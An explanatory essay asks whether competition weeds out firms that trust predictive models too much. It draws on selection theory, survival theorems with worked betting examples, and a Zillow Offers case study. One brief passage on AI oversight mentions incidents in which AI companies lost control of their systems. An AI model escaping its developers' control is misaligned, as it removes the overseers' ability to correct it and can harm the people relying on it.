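# Does market competition weed out organizations that trust their models too much?

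## The claim that competition corrects over-reliance on models

Market selection is the process by which firms that lose money shrink or close while firms that earn money grow. Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists have used the idea to explain why businesses tend to end up with workable practices even though the people running them often guess and blunder. One version concerns predictive models, which are formulas or programs that turn data into forecasts or scores for an organization to act on. Banks use them to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and shops use them to decide how much stock to order. The argument is that a firm that trusts its model too much will make bad decisions, lose money and give way to a competitor with better judgment, even if no regulator spots the mistake and nobody inside the firm admits it.

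Writers on artificial intelligence have also taken up the argument, because firms now give AI systems work that people used to do or check. Whether the argument holds depends on what it means to trust a model too much.

### Model error and misplaced trust

Every predictive model is sometimes wrong. A firm over-relies on a model when it relies on it more than the model's accuracy in that use justifies, and under-relies when it relies on it less. Both are forms of miscalibrated trust. They describe the firm's decisions, so either can occur with a good model or a bad one.

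Suppose two freight companies each earn $300 on a delivery and owe the customer $1,000 if it arrives late. The first has a crude model whose forecasts can be off by up to four days. Its managers know this, so they promise delivery five days after the forecast date. Nothing arrives late, and the company earns $30,000 on 100 deliveries. The second has a much better model, and half its shipments arrive a day before the forecast date and half a day after. Its managers treat the forecast as exact and promise delivery on that date. On 100 deliveries they earn $30,000, pay $50,000 in penalties and end up losing $20,000. The second company loses money despite its more accurate model, and it would have avoided every penalty by promising delivery one day later.

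That extra day is a margin, or room for error. A limit also protects against error, by capping how much money depends on the forecasts. If the second company had first tried its exact promises on 20 shipments, it would have discovered the problem after losing $4,000. Its managers could also be too cautious. If they added five days to every promise, they would never pay a penalty, but customers in a hurry would go elsewhere, and that loss is harder to see because the company never gets a bill for it.

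The words "in that use" in the definition also matter, because a model's accuracy at work can differ a good deal from its accuracy in testing. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Its training data included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, which nobody can know at the point when a warning would help. A hospital could have matched its trust exactly to the test results and still have over-relied on the tool.

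### Two versions of the selection argument

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian starts from the fact that managers cannot see the future. Each action has a spread of possible results, only one of which will happen, and the spreads of different actions overlap. Managers therefore cannot follow the instruction "maximize profits", because they cannot know beforehand which action will earn the most. Alchian argues that firms survive if they realize profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever reasoning led to those results. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, even if all of them perform poorly.

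Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an observer might call them wise or efficient, although they were only lucky. If the gasoline moves to another road, different travelers can move again, though none of them has changed course. Alchian also borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs will still be playing, and if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen will still be playing after a thousand years. So long survival does not by itself show that a firm has good judgment.

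So a firm that relies too heavily on a shaky forecast and happens to be right earns at least as much profit as a firm that checked its forecast. Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world, the more likely profits were to go to the "venturesome and lucky" over the careful.

In 1953, Milton Friedman used selection for a more ambitious purpose, to defend economists' assumption that firms maximize profit. Critics had objected that real managers do not calculate the most profitable course of action. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a 2017 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, quotes the core of Friedman's reply. Whatever determines a firm's behavior, even habit or chance, the firm prospers if that behavior happens to match what an informed profit-seeker would do. Otherwise it loses resources and can survive only if outsiders supply more.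 Friedman concluded that economists may assume profit maximization, much as one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player knows the mathematics.

Although the two arguments are often conflated, Alchian's, which *Evolutionary Logics* describes as much milder, implies only that surviving firms are better than their rivals, while Friedman's implies that they behave approximately as well as possible. Blume and Easley (2007) point to this gap in *Market Competition and Selection*, noting that selection can work only on behavior already present in the economy, so if no firm maximizes profit, none can survive by doing so. Alchian saw this and doubted that firms would converge on the action they would have chosen with perfect foresight.

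Suppose every company in an industry over-relies on its forecasts, some badly and some mildly. On Alchian's reasoning, the mild cases will tend to outlast the bad ones, luck permitting, and the industry will go on over-relying. Someone following Friedman would conclude that the survivors trust their models about as much as they should. Friedman's stronger argument supports the claim that competition corrects over-reliance, but Alchian's supports only the claim that competition tends to remove the worst cases.

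### The same argument applied to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. In their view it may be transformative, but it is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and its effects will take decades to spread. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems. This work includes auditing systems before and during use, monitoring them so that a person can step in when they misbehave, and building in circuit breakers that stop them automatically when they cross a safety threshold.

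The essay argues that firms will pay for all this mainly because of market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Regulation should then strengthen the incentive and fill any gaps. In this report's terms, a firm over-relies on an AI system when it gives the system more work, with less checking, than its reliability supports, and the essay predicts that doing so will be unprofitable.

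The forecast is that competition will push firms toward some middle amount of checking, and that this amount will be enough. This does not mean the most cautious firm will win. According to the same essay, a firm that has a person approve every AI action will usually lose most of the benefit of automation. Either the person starts approving actions without really checking them, or the firm loses out to a less safe competitor. The claim that the middle amount will be enough brings the argument closer to Friedman's than to Alchian's, since firms could easily beat their rivals with a level of control that was still poor.

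The essay gives reasons why its optimism might be wrong. The competitive benefits of AI could be so large that firms race each other into using it carelessly. A company could also be so big that its bankruptcy would be little consolation, because it might take civilization down with it. After a series of incidents in which AI companies lost control of their own systems, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had been "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions.

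### What has to happen for the correction to work

Every version of the claim relies on a sequence of events, and each event has to happen:

1. The error causes a loss.
2. The loss falls on the firm that made the error.
3. The firm shrinks or closes.
4. The practice goes with it.
5. Better-calibrated firms are there to take its place.

If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The steps are not independent and nobody knows the real odds, but the calculation illustrates why the claim shouldn't be judged by its most plausible step.

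**The error causes a loss.** Over-reliance on a model is a constant risk, but it may not cause a loss for a long time. If the second freight company had an easy season in which every truck ran a day early, it would lose nothing by making exact promises, and its managers would have every reason to think the model deserved their trust. Something similar happened on a much larger scale at the banks whose risk models looked sound until 2008.

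**The loss falls on the firm.** This condition fails when the loss falls on people outside the firm, which economists call an externality. When a sepsis tool misses a case, the patient is harmed first, and the hospital or software company may never bear a loss. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that American meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners once competed by cutting safety, because they could push the cost of accidents onto others and because customers and workers found safety hard to judge. This stopped when regulation made the companies bear those costs. If competition leaves gaps for regulation to fill, many of them will be where firms don't bear the losses they cause.

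**The firm shrinks or closes.** Blume and Easley describe two ways losses could force a firm out. A firm that funds its operations from past earnings eventually uses them up. If a firm depends on investors, they refuse to put in more money and may withdraw what they have already put in. Both outcomes depend on factors that have little to do with the model, such as the firm's cash savings and its investors' patience. Investors who share the managers' mistaken faith in a forecast can keep the firm going for years. At the other extreme, faulty software crippled Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, in a single morning in 2012.

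A firm's exit from the market does not necessarily end the practice of trusting models too much. Exit means that a firm, or one line of its business, closes or that another firm absorbs it. Zillow, for example, shut down its house-buying business, Zillow Offers, after its price forecasts went wrong, but the company carried on. The practice can also survive when a whole firm closes. A software supplier can sell the same model to another customer, and the managers who trusted it can find jobs at a competitor. If the practice looked successful for a while, other firms may have copied it before the trouble started.

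**Better-calibrated firms are still in the market.** Blume and Easley's point about the behavior already present applies here, because careful firms must exist and must have survived the good years. In the easy season, the freight company that promised exact dates would have offered faster delivery than its cautious rival and taken some of that rival's customers. If the cautious firm closes before the hard winter, nobody is left to benefit when the other one fails. This seems the most easily forgotten of the five conditions, perhaps because people tend to imagine the correction starting on the day of the loss.

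### Selection and adaptation

Firms can also adapt, which means surviving and changing their own practice instead of being replaced by other firms. Adaptation and replacement can look alike from outside. Suppose four of ten freight companies promise exact dates. If two of the four go bankrupt, the share that over-relies falls from 40 percent to 25 percent, although no company has changed its practice. If two of the four instead learn to add a day to the dates they promise, the share falls to 20 percent and no company closes.

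Alchian distinguished firms that adapt to their environment from firms that the environment "adopts". In his example, wages rise and every businessman might truthfully say that he has not changed the size of his workforce. Yet the typical firm will come to use less labor, because firms that already used less have lower costs and survive more often. In such a case, an economist can predict a change in the population of firms.

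The difference between selection and adaptation matters in practice. Firms that merely happened to suit the old conditions have learned nothing that would help them in new ones, like the Chicago travelers when the gasoline moves to another road. Adaptation can be quicker and cheaper because a firm can improve its practice without failing, but it depends on people drawing the right lesson.

Alchian discussed two ways in which firms try to adapt. The more common is imitation, in which managers notice what successful firms have in common and copy it. This also spares them from making decisions that become "inexcusable" if they turn out wrong. But outsiders may not see what made a firm successful. A competitor can easily tell that a thriving company uses a forecasting model. It is much harder to tell how many days of margin the company adds to each forecast, or whether it was just lucky.

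The other way is trial and error, which can lead a firm to the best practice only under conditions that Alchian thought rare. The firm must be able to tell whether a trial succeeded and to compare it with what other actions would have brought. It must also be able to improve all the way without first getting worse. Alchian compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock and still be nowhere near the top of the mound. Once conditions are changing, the firm cannot compare one result with another, and Alchian wrote that "trial and error becomes survival or death." A freight company that adds a day to its promised delivery times and then has a good month does not know whether the extra day or the weather was the cause.

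## What economic theory proves about accuracy and survival

Economists have proved that accuracy wins in one setting, a financial market where traders can bet on every possible event. In the simplest version of the proof, each trader keeps the same estimate forever, and only their wealth changes. Companies rarely compete under these conditions, but working through the proof helps show which conditions matter and what happens without them.

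### Betting on every event

Economists call a market complete when traders can buy a separate claim on each possible outcome. The simplest such claim is an Arrow security, which pays one dollar if a particular outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. If the only question is whether it will rain tomorrow, a complete market needs two securities, one that pays if it rains and one that pays if it stays dry. A trader who thinks the others overestimate the chance of rain can buy the second security and profit if it stays dry.

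Suppose Nora and Paul each start with $100 and bet every day on whether it will rain. The true chance of rain is 60 percent each day, regardless of the previous day's weather. Nora estimates 60 percent, while Paul relies fully on a model that puts the chance at 70 percent. Each day, both stake all their money in proportion to their estimates. On the first day, Nora puts $60 on rain and $40 on dry weather, and Paul puts $70 on rain and $30 on dry weather. That makes $130 on rain and $70 on dry weather, and the bets on the correct outcome split the whole $200 in proportion to their size. If it rains, Nora ends the day with $92.31 and Paul with $107.69. If it stays dry, Nora has $114.29 and Paul has $85.71.

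Paul gains on Nora every rainy day, or six days in ten, but he loses in the long run because a dry day costs him almost twice as much as a rainy day earns him. Each rainy day multiplies Nora's wealth relative to Paul's by 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33. Each factor is Nora's probability for that day's weather divided by Paul's. Prices don't affect the factors because Nora and Paul pay the same prices. After ten days, six of them rainy, Nora has about 1.25 times as much as Paul.

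Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into addition. The average daily change in the logarithm of Nora's relative wealth is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.0226.

This number is the relative entropy between the truth and Paul's estimate, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. If Nora were wrong as well, the drift would be Paul's relative entropy minus hers, according to the general formula in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* by Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025). The trader with the smaller relative entropy would eventually hold nearly all the money.

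Staking money in proportion to one's beliefs is a case of the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956. A gambler who follows the rule maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth rather than expected wealth. At the first day's prices, a dry-day security costs 35 cents and pays a dollar with probability 40 percent. A newcomer who put one dollar into dry-day securities alone would get back $1.14 on average, compared with $1.01 for a dollar split the way Nora splits hers. But the newcomer would lose everything on the first rainy day, so even in this market the trader with the highest expected return is not the one who survives.

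### How long the better estimate takes to win

A drift of 0.0226 a day means that Paul's wealth relative to Nora's tends to halve about every 31 days, but luck matters a great deal over short periods. After 30 days Paul is still ahead if it has rained on at least 20 of them. The chance of that is about 29 percent, and an investor who compared their records then would back the wrong trader. A typical day's random swing is nearly ten times the drift. The total drift grows in proportion to the number of days, while the total random swing grows only with the square root of that number, so Nora's advantage eventually shows. After about 250 days, she has a 95 percent chance of being ahead.

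The wait depends heavily on the size of the error. The table gives the same calculations for other estimates that Paul's model might produce.

| Paul's estimate (truth: 60%) | Average log drift per day | Days for his relative wealth to halve | Days until Nora is ahead with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.105 | 7 | about 60 |
| 70% | 0.0226 | 31 | about 250 |
| 65% | 0.0054 | 129 | about 1,000 |
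| 61% | 0.0002 | about 3,300 | about 26,000 |

Halving the error cuts the drift to roughly a quarter. Easley and colleagues show that a trader whose best model is off by a small amount ε can hold out against a well-informed rival for a time proportional to 1/ε². Within a season, competition would remove someone who estimated 80 percent instead of 60, but it would take about 70 years to remove someone who estimated 61. This delay matters because a model can be close to the truth in ordinary times and far off in a crisis.

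The table measures time in independent rounds, and some businesses get through those much faster than others. If a trading desk makes one independent bet on each of the about 250 trading days in a year, Nora would be ahead of Paul with 95 percent probability after about a year. A lender might make 10,000 loans in that year, but they don't count as 10,000 rounds for predicting how many borrowers default in a recession, because one recession hits them all together. If a credit cycle lasts a decade, the lender gets one round per decade. Paul's relative wealth would then take about 310 years to halve, and Nora would need 2,500 years to be ahead with 95 percent probability.

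So gradual drift can't correct a lender's estimate of recession losses. If competition corrects it at all, it must do so through one or two very large losses, which may fall on lenders whose estimates were only slightly worse than their rivals'.

Nora also has the unusual advantage of knowing the true chance from the start. Easley and colleagues study traders who have to learn it. One kind of trader begins with a list of candidate models and shifts weight among them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. If the correct model is on the list, this trader learns quickly and survives. If it is missing, the trader grows more and more certain of the closest wrong model and eventually loses nearly everything to any rival whose method keeps getting closer to the truth, even slowly.

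That can still take a long time. In one of their simulations, the true chance of an outcome was 70 percent. The closest model available to the Bayesian trader put it at 80 percent, while a competing trader that learned more slowly had the correct figure among its options. The Bayesian trader still held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds. In the second half of a million-round run, the slower learner held almost everything. Someone who saw only the early rounds could easily have concluded that the wrong model was as good as the right one.

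Easley and colleagues also propose two safeguards for a trader who doesn't fully trust the list of models. The trader can keep a small minimum weight on every model, so that one that has performed badly can recover if conditions change. Or the trader can run a more cautious method in the background and switch to it permanently if the main one falls further behind than chance would plausibly explain. If the correct model was on the list and conditions stay the same, either safeguard costs only a limited amount, however long the market runs. Both resemble the margins and limits that a freight company might put around its delivery forecasts.

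### What the survival theorem covers

In the rain example, Nora and Paul reinvest everything and follow a fixed betting rule. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) starts from a result of this type that Lawrence Blume and David Easley published in 1992. If all traders save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all the wealth. If nobody follows that rule, the richest traders are not necessarily the most accurate.

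Sandroni then studied traders who choose how much to save and what to buy. He showed that if some traders have correct beliefs and everyone is equally patient, only traders with correct beliefs survive. In 2006, Blume and Easley extended the result to any complete market in which the economy's total resources stay between fixed limits. The traders' attitudes to risk make no difference to who survives. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys the work that followed Sandroni's.

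Traders with different beliefs expect different futures. A trader who is certain that it rains on 70 percent of days in the long run believes that a long-run figure of 60 percent is impossible, and will sell all claims on that future to get more in the futures that seem possible. In a complete market, somebody is always able to buy those claims. If the true figure is 60 percent, the trader has sold everything that turns out to have value.

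Equal patience is an important condition. Suppose that each day Nora reinvests 95 cents of every dollar and spends the rest, while Paul reinvests 98 cents. In Blume and Easley's theory, a trader's survival index is the logarithm of their patience, here the share reinvested, minus the relative entropy of their beliefs. Nora's index is ln(0.95), or about −0.051. Paul's is ln(0.98) − 0.0226, or about −0.043. Since Paul's index is higher, he ends up with nearly all the wealth despite his worse estimate, and the price of the rain security settles at 70 cents. A company that reinvests most of its earnings may similarly be able to outgrow a more accurate rival.

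The theorem also doesn't guarantee an accurate price if no trader is accurate to begin with. In this kind of market, the price of the rain security is the average of the traders' estimates, weighted by their wealth. As money moves between traders, the weights change exactly as a Bayesian would revise the odds on competing models, so the price ends up at the best trader's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

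The price can even move further from the true probability. Suppose Nora leaves and is replaced by Ruth, who has the same wealth as Paul and estimates 50 percent. The price starts at 60 cents, which is exactly right, because their errors cancel. But Ruth's relative entropy is about 0.020 and Paul's is 0.0226, so Ruth slowly takes Paul's money and the price drifts down to 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that when a market selects the most accurate trader, it loses whatever accuracy came from opposite biases cancelling out. Competition can therefore make an industry's forecasts worse even as its forecasters get better, at least if the industry was combining their views.

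For markets to weed out less accurate traders, winnings must also increase what a trader can stake in the next round. This condition matters a lot outside finance. Easley and colleagues note that in auctions or retail pricing, slower learners may earn a profit every period and never be driven out. A shop that makes $1,000 a week with a mediocre stock forecast can stay open next to one that makes $1,200 with a better forecast, as long as $1,000 is enough for the owner. The first shop comes under pressure only if the second uses its extra $200 to cut prices or open another branch.

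### Mistakes that nobody can bet against

When markets are incomplete, a trader who spots a mistake may have no way to profit from it. Blume and Easley construct an example with a single asset and two equally patient buyers. One buyer knows that the asset doubles their money each period, while the other believes that it triples it. Because the optimistic buyer expects a better return, he saves more, while the accurate buyer sensibly spends more now. The two start with equal wealth, but by the tenth period the accurate buyer has less than 3 percent of the total.

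The optimist wins here because the accurate buyer cannot buy anything that pays off when the optimist is wrong. In a more complicated version of the example, adding the missing security makes the market complete, and the optimist vanishes instead. The example is contrived, as Blume and Easley admit, but the problem behind it is common. A freight company that thinks its rival's delivery promises are reckless can't buy a security that pays out when the rival's trucks run late, so it can only make more cautious promises itself and wait.

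Over-confident traders can also earn more for a while because they take more risk. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models traders who underestimate how much returns vary. They buy more of the risky assets, and since those assets pay more on average, they can earn higher expected returns than rational investors. In the model, these traders can come to dominate the market, with a probability close to one that they eventually hold a high share of total wealth, even though they take excessive risks and spend more. This result counts against the expectation that competition will punish firms that trust their risk models too much.

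Blume and Easley object that the model fixes prices from outside, so the over-confident traders never really trade with the rational ones. They also object that if over-confident traders came to own most of a real market, their demand would set the prices, and rational traders might profit from that.

Blume and Easley's other objection is that De Long and colleagues let the group of traders become infinitely large before letting time run on, which gets the long run wrong. Suppose many traders bet repeatedly on their own coin flips, and each bet raises a trader's wealth by 80 percent on heads and halves it on tails. The average outcome is a gain of 15 percent a round, but one head and one tail together leave a trader with 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 of the original stake, so a typical trader gets poorer over time. An infinitely large group would always have enough very lucky traders to keep its average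 wealth growing. In any real group, there are eventually too few lucky traders to do this, and total wealth shrinks toward zero.

The objections seem strong in the long run but are weaker over the next ten years. A large industry of over-confident firms can produce impressive growth and a few spectacular winners for quite some time, and the number of rounds in the table above gives an idea of how long that might be. Outside investors see the winners and may well conclude that the firms' confidence was justified.

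Theorists have also found cases in which investors who trust information too little outlast those who trust it too much. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) studies investors who all see the same public signal about economic growth but differ in how informative they think it is. If all of them overrate the signal, or all underrate it, the one closest to the truth outlasts the others. If some overrate it and others underrate it, a trader who wrongly dismisses a useful signal as pure noise can outlast one who relies on it far too heavily.

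### From traders to firms

Applying these results to companies takes another step, because a company does more than place bets. Alchian and Friedman had companies in mind from the start, and other economists soon asked what a model of the selection process would look like. In 1957, Tjalling Koopmans objected that if economists believe in profit maximization because of natural selection, then "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization". He meant that they should model the process and see what follows from it.

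Sidney Winter made Friedman's argument precise in work from 1964 onward, later with Richard Nelson. Blume and Easley describe the central idea: companies grow by reinvesting their profits, so the ones that maximize profit grow fastest and eventually dominate. Nelson and Winter got this result in a model in which prices never change and every company can use the same technology. Under those assumptions, one way of running a company is always best. But they also pointed out one of the argument's main weaknesses. The ranking may depend on market conditions, in which case the most profitable practice in one year can fall behind in another.

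Changing prices are a serious complication. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) asked whether a market of growing and shrinking companies ends up where a market of profit maximizers would. They found that if the market settles down, only profit maximizers remain. But it may never settle down, and inefficient companies can drive out efficient ones in the process.

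For example, suppose the most accurate lenders in a town rely on experienced loan officers, while a less accurate competitor relies on software. As the accurate lenders earn more and expand, they compete for the same few officers and push up the officers' pay. Eventually the software lender becomes more profitable and takes the lead. Demand for loan officers then falls, their pay drops, and relying on them becomes attractive again, provided some lender still does. Which type is more profitable depends on how much of the market each already has.

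Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, concluded that a profit-maximizing company is certain to go bankrupt eventually. They defined such a company as one that maximizes the expected total of its future dividends, counting later dividends for less than earlier ones.

The argument is that each extra dollar kept in the business earns a little less than the previous one, so beyond some level of reserves the owners are better off taking the money out. The company pays out everything above that level, so its reserves never exceed a fixed amount. However large that amount is, a long enough run of bad luck will use it up, and given unlimited time, such a run is bound to come.

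Suppose a company has a 60 percent chance of earning $1 million each month and a 40 percent chance of losing $1 million. It starts with $5 million in reserve and pays out anything above that. On average, it will fail after about six years. If it paid out nothing and let its reserves build up, it would have about an 87 percent chance of never failing. Paying out nothing forever would be pointless for the owners, but Dutta and Radner show that a company can pay a steady dividend, set below its average earnings, and still have some chance of surviving forever.

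Such companies can also find investors, as long as they offer the market return and that return is lower than the best a company could offer. Dutta and Radner conclude that if new companies are diverse enough, practically all the survivors after a long time will be companies that did not maximize profits.

In the example, the company that goes bankrupt and the company that survives have the same earnings and could be trusting the same model equally, but they keep different amounts of cash. A company with poor judgment and large reserves might outlast one with good judgment and small reserves, so survival in a market may be better evidence of savings than of forecasting skill. Reserves matter most when a single loss can be ruinous, and that possibility also changes how growth is calculated.

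Dutta and Radner's result depends on what counts as failure. The company in their model cannot raise more money once its reserves are gone. They argue informally that refinancing is costly, and that allowing takeovers may or may not change the result much. If investors could cheaply rescue a well-run company after a run of bad luck, its thin reserves would matter much less.

### When a mistake changes what rivals do

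In the survival theorem, traders' bets move prices, but each trader ignores that effect when deciding what to buy. Companies with only a few competitors have good reason to consider how their decisions affect prices, and their rivals react to what they do. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, points out that a company with market power may gain from what he calls "spiteful" behavior. If a price war cuts a company's own profit from $10 million to $8 million and its rival's from $10 million to $5 million, the company is poorer but better placed to outlast its rival. This fits Alchian's remark that a firm only has to beat its actual competitors.

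A company can end up in a similar position through an honest mistake. In *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020), He and Libgober examine companies that meet in pairs and each decide how much to produce. The price falls as their combined output rises. Before deciding, each company gets a private forecast of demand, and the two forecasts are partly correlated. Most companies know how strong this correlation is, but a few newcomers overestimate it, so they assume too readily that the other company's forecast matches their own.

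When a newcomer's forecast is high, it expects its rival to produce a lot and lower the price. The rival produces less than expected, so the price is higher than the newcomer predicted. The newcomer wrongly concludes that extra production doesn't lower the price much, and over time it produces more than an accurate company would. Its rivals, which understand the market correctly, respond by producing less, so the newcomer earns a higher profit than they do.

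This depends on many details. If the newcomers already know how strongly prices respond to production, the same mistake about correlation makes them less aggressive, and they earn less than accurate companies. If newcomers compete only with each other, overestimating the correlation hurts them and underestimating it helps. He and Libgober find more generally that the chance to learn from data increases the number of ways a mistaken view can beat a correct one, because a company with a flawed model can adjust to each new market and still keep the flaw. Experience therefore may not correct misplaced trust in a model.

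A company can benefit from a wrong model only through the way its rivals respond. He and Libgober show that when companies face a problem on their own, those with a correct view of it do at least as well in the long run as those with a wrong one, setting aside cases where the data can't be used to distinguish the two views. For example, a freight company that misjudges how late its own trucks run pays the penalties itself and gains nothing from its competitors' reactions.

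## How Zillow Offers turned forecasting errors into losses

Like the freight company, a company that buys houses at prices based on its own model pays for its own mistakes. The American property website Zillow ran such a business, Zillow Offers, from 2018 to 2021. It was one of a small group of instant buyers, or iBuyers, which make quick cash offers on homes and resell the homes a few months later. Opendoor started this trade in 2014, and Offerpad had joined by 2017. The property broker Redfin ran a smaller operation called RedfinNow.

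### From the offer to the resale

Zillow was already known for the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's value that it had published since 2006. An owner who liked the estimate could ask Zillow for an offer. Shareholders who later sued the company describe the next steps in their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022). Pricing staff adjusted the estimate, and other models forecast how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow's initial offer was the price at which it expected to resell. If the owner was interested, Zillow inspected the home and subtracted the cost of repairs from the offer. The owner could choose a closing date 7 to 90 days away. Zillow then repaired the home and listed it on the open market.

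Zillow planned to make money from the fee it charged sellers and from related services such as mortgages, not from rising home prices. It aimed to come within 2 percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold, or $6,000 either way on a $300,000 home. Chief executive Rich Barton explained on Zillow's (2021) third-quarter earnings call that this required forecasting home prices accurately three to six months ahead.

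### Why pricing errors do not average out

If a model is right on average, its overestimates and underestimates would cancel across thousands of homes bought at random. But owners decide whether to accept each offer, and they know things about their homes that the model doesn't take into account.

Suppose an algorithm values 90 similar-looking homes at $300,000 each. Of these, 30 are actually worth $280,000, 30 are worth $300,000 and 30 are worth $320,000, so the algorithm is right on average. The owners know what their homes are worth because they know about things like damp walls and noisy neighbors. Each would accept up to $12,000 less than their home is worth to avoid months of viewings. The company's fee is about what an agent would charge, so it doesn't affect their choice.

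If the company offers everyone $300,000, the owners of the best homes decline and the other 60 accept. Those 60 homes are worth $290,000 on average, so the company overpays by $10,000 a home even though its algorithm has no bias. The table gives the result for other offers, before fees, repairs and selling costs.

| Offer | Homes bought | Average value of those homes | Gain or loss per home |
|---|---|---|---|
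| $285,000 | 30 | $280,000 | −$5,000 |
| $290,000 | 60 | $290,000 | $0 |
| $300,000 | 60 | $290,000 | −$10,000 |
| $321,000 | 90 | $300,000 | −$21,000 |

This is adverse selection, the tendency of better-informed counterparties to accept mainly the offers that are bad for whoever made them. The company can protect itself by offering $10,000 less than the algorithm's estimate. An even lower offer can backfire, because at $285,000 only the owners of the worst homes accept. If the company offers 7 percent above the estimate, it buys every home and loses $21,000 on each.

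Adverse selection also makes the model hard to test. In February 2021, Zillow's chief analytics officer said in a television interview that when owners turned down an offer and sold elsewhere, their homes went for within 1 percent of Zillow's offer. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because it covers only homes that Zillow didn't buy. In the example, the owners who decline $300,000 sell for $320,000. If declined homes had sold for exactly what the company offered, the homes it did buy would probably have been worth less than it paid.

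Errors about the whole market don't cancel out either. Suppose the algorithm misjudges each home by $20,000 in a random direction. Across 10,000 homes bought at random, the errors would typically average out to about $200 per home. But if prices everywhere come in 5 percent below the forecast, the company loses $15,000 on every $300,000 home, however many it owns.

### What instant buyers chose to buy

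Instant buyers seem to have understood the danger. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) used property records for 2013 to 2018 from Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and a suburban county near Atlanta. They compared about 6,000 purchases by instant buyers with other sales of homes with the same recorded features, in the same zip code and quarter. Instant buyers paid 3.6 percent less than other buyers, or about $9,000 on an average home, and later sold for 1.6 percent more than other sellers. This gave them a spread of about 5 percent between buying and selling prices, before running costs and on top of their fees.

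Buchak and colleagues identified homes that an algorithm would struggle to price by fitting a simple pricing formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before instant buyers existed, and looking at where it went wrong. Even in cities where they were active, instant buyers bought none of the 25% of homes that were hardest to price. They also avoided homes that usually take a long time to sell, since an empty house earns nothing and may develop unnoticed leaks. Risk aversion alone might explain these choices, but instant buyers also earned their lowest returns on the harder-to-price homes they did buy, which is what adverse selection would produce.

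Inspecting every home more thoroughly wouldn't solve the problem, because it takes time and owners accept a lower price mainly to get a quick sale. In a housing market model that Buchak and colleagues fitted to their data, instant buyers handle about 5 percent of sales and close each purchase in 15 days. When they needed ten more days to reach the same accuracy, their share fell below 1 percent. When they stayed fast but valued homes much less accurately, it fell below 2 percent.

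The same model gives a reason to expect trouble in a booming market. If homes sell within about 30 days anyway, owners of good homes have little reason to accept a lower price for a quicker sale. In the simulation, the instant buyer's share then drops almost to zero, and about 80 percent of the homes it buys after a favorable valuation are low quality. In June 2021, the typical listing found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67 percent of American metropolitan areas, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues conclude that instant buyers should have shrunk that year. They applied the model to 2021 only after Zillow had closed its unit, so this was an explanation after the fact, though their 2020 draft had already described the conflict between speed and accuracy.

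### Zillow's race to grow

Zillow Offers opened in April 2018 with two test markets, Las Vegas and Phoenix. In early 2019, when all of Zillow brought in $1.3 billion a year, Barton set a goal of $20 billion in yearly revenue within three to five years. That meant buying and selling 5,000 homes a month. He expected the cost per home to fall as the business grew, and he thought the market had room for only a few large companies. He told investors that Zillow was "racing to scale."

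Zillow Offers paused purchases when the pandemic arrived in 2020 and resumed them as home prices took off. Its forecasts turned out too low, an error that happened to go in its favor. Homes it sold in the last quarter of 2020 returned 6.7 percent before interest, and those sold in the first quarter of 2021 returned 5.5 percent, both far above the target range of -2 to 2 percent. The stock market rewarded Zillow for the error. Deutsche Bank raised its valuation of the business, and another brokerage called the 2020 result a "real proof point" while admitting that rising prices explained much of it.

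The same error slowed Zillow's growth. Its forecasts were too low, so its offers put sellers off, and it bought only 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report that the shareholders quote at length, describes a spring meeting at which a senior vice president declared a "code red" because Zillow was falling behind Opendoor. A former data scientist told the shareholders' lawyers that the company had concluded it was "under-modeling" price growth.

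If a company expects its forecasts to be within 2 percent and then misses by about 6 percent two quarters in a row, the forecasts may be biased, in which case it should shift them upward. They may also be much less reliable than it assumed, in which case it should widen its margins and buy fewer homes. Zillow raised its prices and bought more homes. In June it also introduced a new version of the Zestimate based on neural networks, which it advertised as a major gain in accuracy.

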